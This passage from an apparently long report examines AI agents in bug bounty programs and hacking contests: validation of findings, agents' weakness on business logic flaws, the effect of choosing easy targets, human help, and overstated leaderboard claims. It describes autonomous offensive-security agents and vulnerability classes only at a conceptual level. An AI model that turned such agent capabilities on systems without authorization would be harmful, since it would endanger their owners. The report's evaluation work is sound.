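| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another visitor's browser | The code runs in a test browser |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the website's server send requests | A request reaches a server that the tester controls |
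| XML external entities | Make the server read a file or contact another server while it processes a document | The file's contents or the request appear |
| Remote code execution | Run commands on the server | The server returns the result of a harmless command |

Such checks also help during the search. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) points out that an agent can try an input, observe that nothing happened and use that failure to choose the next input. Without a clear sign of success, the agent can't measure its progress.

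### Why a refund is harder to test

Business logic flaws usually don't show up as abnormal responses from a website. Suppose an online shop refunds customers as soon as they request a return, and lets them cancel the return afterwards. A dishonest customer could collect the refund, cancel the return and keep the goods. Every request would be a normal use of the website and get a normal response.

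To recognize the flaw, a tester has to know that the shop should give a refund only if the customer returns the goods. This is not always true, because some shops let customers keep cheap items to save on return shipping. A validator could confirm that the customer kept the goods and got the money back, but not that the shop objected.

These flaws can be more serious than their technical simplicity suggests. The invoice flaw described earlier scored 6.5 (medium) under CVSS. But under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, programs should rate a flaw as critical if it gives ordinary users direct access to many people's sensitive data. The invoice flaw would probably qualify as critical if the invoices showed full credit card numbers and anyone could open an account.

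In November 2026, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz that AI is "less reliable" on some weaknesses, such as abuse of a refund process. She declined to predict how long people would keep their advantage. She had gone further in July, writing in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that the most successful researchers "do work the models cannot" (Sprague, 2026).

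HackerOne earns money from companies that want people to test their software, so it benefits from this view. Its evidence is also indirect, because its survey shows how researchers' work has changed, not which flaws AI is unable to find. Of the 408 researchers surveyed, all active on HackerOne's own platform, 72% called business logic flaws their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs (HackerOne, 2026).

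AI may even have caused some of the growth. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague said researchers were increasingly building AI tools to find logic flaws.

### AI and logic flaws in 2026

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Discovery or Memorization?*. They tested AI agents on 132 real business logic flaws from public advisories. One flaw let an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator and then act as that administrator. The program gave the same success message as when users created tokens for themselves.

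The researchers removed product names and other clues so that the models could not simply recall a published flaw. They also added a hidden check for each flaw's specific effect. Six agents had up to 20 minutes and $5 for each attempt, and they had access to the source code in half of the attempts.

The best agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. The six agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws. Access to source code raised their combined success rate from 11% to 18%.

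Agents failed most often because they did not work out who should be allowed to do what, which accounted for 35% of failures. For the best agent this share was 59%, which suggests that the problem remains even when an agent does the rest of the work well. Another 24% of failures came from poorly managed tests. On one online shop, for instance, an agent kept trying invented order numbers instead of placing an order.

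Giving the agents more time helped little. The researchers chose ten flaws that no agent had found, added two newer models, and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Only 8 of the 160 planned attempts succeeded. However, the providers' safeguards blocked every attempt with the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't measure that model's ability.

Agents do much better on some other tests. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a success rate of 84.5% on CyberGym, where agents have to reproduce known flaws. But they get the source code and a description of the flaw, so the type of flaw explains only part of the difference.

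The 23% may also understate how useful an agent would be in a bug bounty program. Yang and colleagues gave credit only for the flaw they had selected. One agent reported four other real defects in Gitea, a service for storing code, and some of those might have been valid reports on HackerOne.

Success rose from 21% to 41% on 20 of the flaws when the researchers restored the software's name. Companies often write their own websites, and an agent would have less published information to recall about those, so 21% is probably the better guide to how it would do on them.

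Agents can find many more flaws when their search is better organized. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent work through a web application's source code systematically. The system found 19 of 30 real access control flaws. An agent with the same model but no such structure found 3, and two conventional code scanners found none. One of the paper's examples is an invoice flaw like the one described earlier. Many of the system's findings were still doubtful, and a language model that reviewed them confirmed only 51%.

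*LogicScan* (2026) describes another way to infer what a developer intended. The method extracts common rules from smart contracts already in use and looks for contracts that enforce them weakly or not at all. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of findings that are correct, was 85%. It should work best on contracts that resemble many others, because a rule that only one project needs would not appear elsewhere.

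These results support Sprague's claim that AI is less reliable on business logic, but not her claim that models can't do the work. They also don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the logic itself. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that agents failed consistently on web services with several components, and that logins often hindered them. A refund page has both problems, because a tester needs an account, a payment and an order before starting.

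### Who chooses the targets

The results also depend on where the systems searched. XBOW ranked possible targets to "maximize our return on investment", and FireCompass started with websites that programs had just added. They may not always have chosen the easiest sites, since a harder one may offer a larger reward. But neither company has published how many sites it searched without finding anything, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate per site.

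Some programs put their targets off limits to AI systems by banning automation. Of the 590 programs that pwnkit examined in May 2026, 231 paid bounties and were accepting reports, and 59 of those (26%) banned automation. If the 59 tend to have better-protected websites than the rest, AI systems that obey the rules look stronger than they are. Their websites could equally be less protected, as pwnkit published no information on this. In 2025, Prins asked programs to reconsider such bans and judge reports by their quality.

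Rank can also affect the choice of targets. A high reputation makes a researcher eligible for invitations to private programs, which have fewer competitors. XBOW searched both private and public programs, so points from easy targets could have given it access to better targets.

The third influence is where rivals choose to work. About half of the programs pwnkit counted pay nothing, which makes them unattractive to people who live on bounties. Williams reports that of the programs that cut their rewards, 73% received fewer valid reports and 50% received fewer critical ones. She gives no figures for programs that kept their rewards the same, so other causes may have contributed.

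The gap between XBOW's results at Disney and AT&T fits this explanation, but the programs' policies also differ. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* wrote that Snapchat never marks a report invalid. A high share of valid reports can therefore result from a lenient program rather than a weak website.

### A thousand weak targets against ten hard ones

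An invented example shows how much the choice of targets can affect rank. An AI system searches 1,000 weak websites in programs that pay nothing, while an expert searches ten well-protected websites in programs that pay. Both are scored under HackerOne's rules.

| | AI system | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 weak | 10 hard |
| Valid reports | 60 medium | 5 critical |
| Reports marked not applicable | 10 | 0 |
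| Valid reports per 100 targets | 6 | 50 |
| Points from report outcomes | 420 − 50 = 370 | 35 |
| Points from bounties | 0 | 5 × 50 = 250 |
| Reputation gained | 370 | 285 |

The system ranks higher than the expert, even though the expert's targets were much harder and the expert's success rate per target was eight times as high. If the system found flaws on 1% of hard websites, it would have about a 10% chance of finding a flaw on at least one of the expert's ten.

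An ordinary bounty earns 15 points, even when the reward is tiny. If the weak websites paid such bounties, the system would need only 13 valid reports to overtake the expert, assuming none of its reports were rejected.

Awarding more points for severe flaws would not necessarily change the ranking. Under HackenProof's fixed values, the expert would earn 500 points for five critical reports, and the system would earn 1,800 for 60 medium-severity reports. The system would earn 600 even if all 60 were low severity.

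Under HackerOne's standards, a program that receives many reports of the same widespread problem should normally pay in full for the first three and give a single bonus for the rest. This limit has little effect on a system that spreads its reports over hundreds of programs.

### What live targets add

XBOW could answer criticism of its targets by arguing that no prepared test is as varied. Its post says that HackerOne's targets range from the newest technology to 30-year-old systems and would be almost impossible to simulate. The targets' owners, not XBOW, also decide which reports are valid. A system that does well on HackerOne can therefore cope with unfamiliar websites and find flaws that matter to their owners.

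The variety of live systems is a good reason to test on them, but the targets can still include too many easy ones. A website's owner can confirm that a flaw is real without knowing whether an expert would have found it within minutes. A fairer test would use a random sample of the permitted websites, or give people and AI systems the same list.

Target selection does not explain everything AI has found. XBOW's HackerOne reports included a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' secure remote access product, that affected more than 2,000 hosts. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. These are among the most heavily tested programs in the world. However, outsiders could check only a few of the flaws it had found, because more than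 99% were still unpatched at the time.

The next table compares the targets in the main cases. People and AI agents searched the same live systems only in the university network case.

| Case | Live or prepared | Source code | Flaws | Who chose the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW and FireCompass on HackerOne | Live websites | No | Natural | The companies, within the programs' rules |
| ARTEMIS at a university | Live network | No | Natural | The researchers |
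| Capture-the-flag contests | Prepared puzzles and services | Sometimes | Planted | The organizers |
| DARPA's final | Prepared copies of real projects | Yes | Mostly planted | The organizers |
| AISLE on OpenSSL, Claude on Firefox | Real software, not a live service | Yes | Natural | The AI developers |
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2025 | Real software, not a live service | Yes | Natural | Google, possibly after a lead from attackers |
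| Anthropic's scanner on curl | Real software, not a live service | Yes | Natural | A curl maintainer, who signed up |
| V12 in audit contests | Real smart contracts | Yes | Natural | Zellic, from the contests on offer |

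## Human help and what companies disclose

Besides choosing an AI system's targets, people may steer its search, confirm what it finds, and write or edit the report. Shinobi, which sells an AI agent of the same name for penetration testing, describes this division of work in unusual detail. Its agent ranked first on a HackerOne leaderboard for businesses on August 10, 2026.

For each target, Shinobi's staff entered the permitted domains and the program's restrictions, and sometimes created accounts. The agent then studied the application, planned its attacks, tested the flaws it found and wrote instructions for reproducing them. Staff verified every flaw by hand, edited the reports and chose which ones to submit, mostly those of high or critical severity.

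The table sorts the main cases in the same way. "Unclear" means the accounts discussed in earlier sections don't provide enough information to decide. In capture-the-flag contests, a server confirms each flag and nobody has to write a report.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who steered the search | Who confirmed the finding | Who wrote the report | Level of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's finalists | Organizers | The systems | The systems | The systems | Autonomous |
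| ARTEMIS at a university | Researchers | ARTEMIS, with an observer | ARTEMIS | ARTEMIS | Autonomous |
| Agents at the campus contest, first run | Organizers | The agents | Server | Nobody | Autonomous |
| V12 in audit contests | Zellic | V12 | V12 | V12; staff reformatted it | Autonomous, by Zellic's account |
| Codegate's agent | Organizers | The agent | Server | Nobody | Autonomous, by press accounts |
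| Anthropic's scanner on curl | A curl maintainer | The scanner | Curl's maintainers | The scanner | Probably autonomous |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Software and staff | XBOW | Validators, then staff | Unclear | Human-reviewed |
| FireCompass on HackerOne | Software | Its agents | Agents, then staff | Unclear | Human-reviewed |
| Shinobi on HackerOne | Staff | Shinobi | Shinobi, then staff | Shinobi; staff edited it | Human-reviewed |
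| Claude on Firefox | Anthropic's researchers | Researchers and Claude | Anthropic's staff, later Mozilla | Unclear | Human-steered |
| BoxPwnr at NeuroGrid | Organizers | 0ca and the agents | Server | Nobody | Human-steered |
| Pwn de queijo at the DEF CON qualifier | Organizers | Players and agents | Server | Nobody | Human-steered |
| CAI at AI vs Humans | Organizers | Accounts differ | Server | Nobody | Unclear |
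| AISLE on OpenSSL | AISLE's staff | Unclear | AISLE's staff | Unclear | Unclear |
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2025 | Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| HACKBOX.AI on HackerOne | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In four cases, the published evidence does not show how much humans helped. HACKBOX does not say what its staff did, AISLE and Google do not say how closely people directed the search, and accounts of CAI's autonomy differ.

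### Systems called "fully autonomous"

DARPA's finalists can be called "fully autonomous" because nobody could intervene in their operation for six days. XBOW also called its system "fully autonomous", although staff had to approve all of its reports.

Petrov and Volkov applied the phrase to every agent at AI vs Humans, including CAI. CAI's developers are less consistent. In April 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) said in *CAI* that their system had "full automation across all capabilities", but they also stressed the importance of human oversight. Two months later, Mayoral-Vilches called it "semi-autonomous" in *Cybersecurity AI*, his critique of XBOW's claim. In a later paper on their five contests, the developers say that CAI can get through whole competitions automatically, "with humans teleoperating". Teleoperating could mean anything from watching a screen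 to choosing the next puzzle, so it's unclear how much help CAI had at AI vs Humans.

The critique places any system that needs a person's approval to continue at level 3 of its scale or lower. It gives CAI as an example of level 4, yet states that systems at that level still require human oversight. Under that rule, CAI would drop to level 3 whenever its supervisor had to approve a step.

Some reporters were cautious about the phrase. In *AI Seizes Top Spot on Leaderboard for White Hat Hackers*, Al-Sibai repeated XBOW's description but warned that such claims often turn out to be more complicated.

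None of these labels covers the help people give a system before it starts. Imperturbable, an entrant at AI vs Humans, spent 17 hours on an agent that solved as many challenges as CAI did after about 500 hours of work. Imperturbable's work included adjusting the prompts to stop the model from guessing flags. When XBOW later announced a $120 million investment, it wrote that some of the world's top hackers help train its system.

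People may also have to supply knowledge about each target. De Moor told Bloomberg, in the story carried by The Star, that people had to tell XBOW that a medical website should keep prescriptions private. A customer who has to explain such rules has done much of the work of finding the flaw, even if the agent then runs without help.

### How a result grows

Companies, researchers and journalists have all described results more broadly than the original measure allows.

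| Original measure | Later wording |
|---|---|
| FireCompass: third on HackerOne's US board for businesses and web applications, April to June 2026 | "The world's top three" |
| XBOW: first on HackerOne's US board by reputation, April to June 2025 | An AI that "rivals and surpasses top-tier human hackers" |
| CAI at AI vs Humans: first among the AI teams, 20th or 21st overall | "A top-20 position worldwide" |
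| CAI at the Dragos contest: sixth after 48 hours, after a brief lead | "Rank #1 at Dragos OT" |
| GPT-5: 25th of 368 active teams in one qualifier | Better than "93% of human experts in elite cybersecurity competitions" |

FireCompass broadens its claim within a single press release. The headline puts the agent in "HackerOne's Top 3", and a subheading has it in the world's top 3. The chief executive, Bikash Barai, then concludes that attackers with little money "can be as powerful as the world's top hackers". He draws this conclusion without mentioning the US filter, and he treats a rank based on points as a measure of ability.

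The business filter matters even more than the country. FireCompass says in its blog post that its agent competed against human researchers. The agent did compete with them to report flaws first, but the board where it came third did not include individuals. EC-Council opens more carefully, but it reprints Barai's statement and lists two July ranks as results of the April-to-June experiment. Shinobi similarly claims in its headline that its agent topped "the HackerOne leaderboard", and mentions only in a screenshot caption that this was the business board.

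XBOW published an account of its US rank on June 24, 2025, the same day it announced a $75 million funding round. The funding announcement, *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* (De Moor, 2025), opens with the claim about top-tier hackers and cites the rank as evidence. HackerOne had confirmed the rank, so the timing doesn't cast doubt on it, but a company raising money has a reason to overstate what a rank proves.

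*XBOW’s AI reached the top ranks on HackerOne*, Help Net Security's report on the funding round, broadened the claim again by ranking XBOW first on HackerOne's "global leaderboard". XBOW's own posts that day claimed first place only in the US.

CAI's "top-20 position" matches Petrov and Volkov's table, where it ranks 20th, but not its developers' later paper, where it ranks 21st. The Decoder's headline about the same contest says that AI agents outperform human teams, but its article says, more accurately, that the agents beat most of the human teams.

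Two papers by largely the same people report different results for CAI at the Dragos contest. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) calls CAI a "Top-10 Ranker" in its title, which matches its sixth-place finish. The later paper ranks it first, based on its peak around the seventh hour. That paper also says CAI "maintained" an average percentile of 99.04 across its five contests. This figure must come from CAI's peak ranks, because its final ranks and the field sizes in the same paper give an average of about 94.

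Reworr and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-5 beat 93% of humans in one event. In their introduction, they are less careful and extend this to "elite cybersecurity competitions" in general. But even the abstract refers to humans when the competitors were teams. A team's score doesn't show how many of its members the model could have beaten individually, and many of those members may not have been experts.

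Pogorelec's article opens with the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, where agents competed inside human teams. But the headline result, that the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, comes from NeuroGrid in November 2025. Pogorelec explains this near the end, so anyone who summarized only the headline and opening would attribute the result to the 2026 benchmark.

Hack The Box, which hosted NeuroGrid, also drew a much broader conclusion from the competition. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, its briefing for security chiefs, warns that "AI adversaries operate at 2–3x your team's baseline output". NeuroGrid measured how many puzzles volunteers solved with and without AI. It did not test attackers or compare them with any company's staff.

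### Ten contests and one announcement

A company can also mislead readers without changing a word, by publishing only its best result. Suppose an AI agent is exactly average, so that in a contest with 100 teams it is equally likely to finish in any place. The company enters it in ten such contests, with these results:

| Contest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
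| Rank | 62 | 35 | 88 | 7 | 51 | 74 | 19 | 46 | 93 | 28 |

The company correctly announces that its agent came seventh of 100 teams, but the agent's average rank was 50th. An average agent has a 10% chance of placing in the top ten in a single contest. Over ten contests, its chance of doing so at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of placing seventh or better at least once is about 50%.

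Seventh place would therefore be fairly good evidence of skill if the company had entered one contest, and weak evidence if it had entered ten. The announcement reads the same in both cases. (Real agents differ in skill, and the best result misleads less if an agent performs about equally well everywhere.)

A company can also choose among HackerOne's many leaderboards, which cover different countries, periods and types of flaw, and announce the one on which it ranks highest. These boards overlap, so the calculation above doesn't apply exactly, but more boards still mean more chances of a good rank. A company can similarly choose which tasks to cite when it compares its system's speed with people's. CAI's first paper reports that the system was up to 3,600 times faster than people on particular tasks, but 11 times faster on average.

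Claims about several contests can be selective too. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports a claim by Tenzai, which has an autonomous penetration-testing system, about its rank across several contests. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know who chose those contests and whether Tenzai entered any others.

Anthropic published Claude's poor results as well as its good ones. Claude placed in the top 3% of registered teams at picoCTF, but it solved nothing in two other contests and fell from fourth place to 39th in another.

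Selection can also happen before a contest, when companies decide whether to enter. None of the nine startups invited to AI vs Humans took part. If companies stay away when they expect a poor result, the published ranks will make AI systems look better than they are, even if every entrant reports honestly.

### What a claim needs

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a claim about a leaderboard or contest. The table shows what four companies published about their HackerOne claims. An entry in those claims is a report, whereas in a contest claim it would be each contest the company entered.

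| Information | XBOW, June 2025 | FireCompass | Shinobi | HACKBOX.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | Nearly 1,060 reports | 205 reports | No total | No |
| All outcomes | Yes, with a small gap | For 150 reports | Percentages only | No |
| Staff hours | No | One shift a day | No | No |
| Cost | No | $5,000 a month, described in two ways | No | No |
| The board | US leaderboard | Yes, with filters for three ranks | Business leaderboard | "Overall rankings" |
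| The period | Not stated | Yes | A date, but no period | Fourth quarter of 2025 |

Reported outcomes should include the findings that staff discarded. If an agent produces 200 suspected flaws, staff discard 100, and programs accept 80 of the rest, the company can advertise an 80% acceptance rate, although only 40% of the agent's findings led to an accepted report. None of the four companies discloses how many findings its staff discarded.

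This makes Shinobi's figures hard to interpret. The company says programs accepted more than 80% of its reports and marked the rest as duplicates, which would mean they closed none as informative or not applicable. Those two outcomes made up 28% of XBOW's decided reports and 42% of FireCompass's. Shinobi's agent may be much better, its staff may have removed the weak findings, or the percentages may leave some reports out. In its post, the company also lists 161 vulnerabilities by type but does not say whether these are findings, submitted reports or accepted ones.

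Staff hours would show how much a result depends on people, and the cost would show whether others could afford to repeat it. CAI's developers complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much its models' contest results cost or how many tokens they used. They say they cut their own price for a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119, but they count their own model as almost free because subscribers pay a flat fee for unlimited use, which does not reflect the cost of running it.

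### The companies' side

We know that programs accepted few of the reports from XBOW and FireCompass only because both companies published their counts of duplicates and informative reports. HACKBOX did not publish figures that allow the same calculation. Readers who look only for weaknesses in published figures will therefore judge the companies that disclosed the most too harshly compared with those that disclosed less.

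FireCompass advises buyers not to judge an AI tool by its leaderboard rank alone, because rank also depends on how quickly the company files its reports. It recommends asking how many of the tool's findings were real. De Moor described XBOW's trouble with medical prescriptions in the same story that announced his funding.

The companies can also point out that program owners, who had no reason to favor an AI company, decided which reports were valid. The counts of valid reports, 433 for XBOW and 19 for FireCompass, therefore do not depend on how the companies' marketing describes them.

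Confidentiality limits what companies can disclose about individual findings. Some of XBOW's targets were in private programs. Many of the flaws it reported were still unfixed in June 2025, so publishing full details could have helped attackers. De Moor named Amazon, Disney, PayPal and Sony among the companies that received XBOW's reports, but declined to name XBOW's customers. FireCompass and Shinobi describe their most serious findings without naming the affected companies.

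An objection in the critique of XBOW is that the company's published examples leave out the exact attacks and some of the agent's reasoning. XBOW may have had good reason to withhold these details if the owner had not fixed the flaw or the record contained private data. Confidentiality is a much weaker explanation for the gaps in the table, because the total number of reports, the hours of review and the number of findings that staff rejected would not identify a customer or expose an unfixed flaw. Costs are more sensitive, since competitors could use them to set their own prices.
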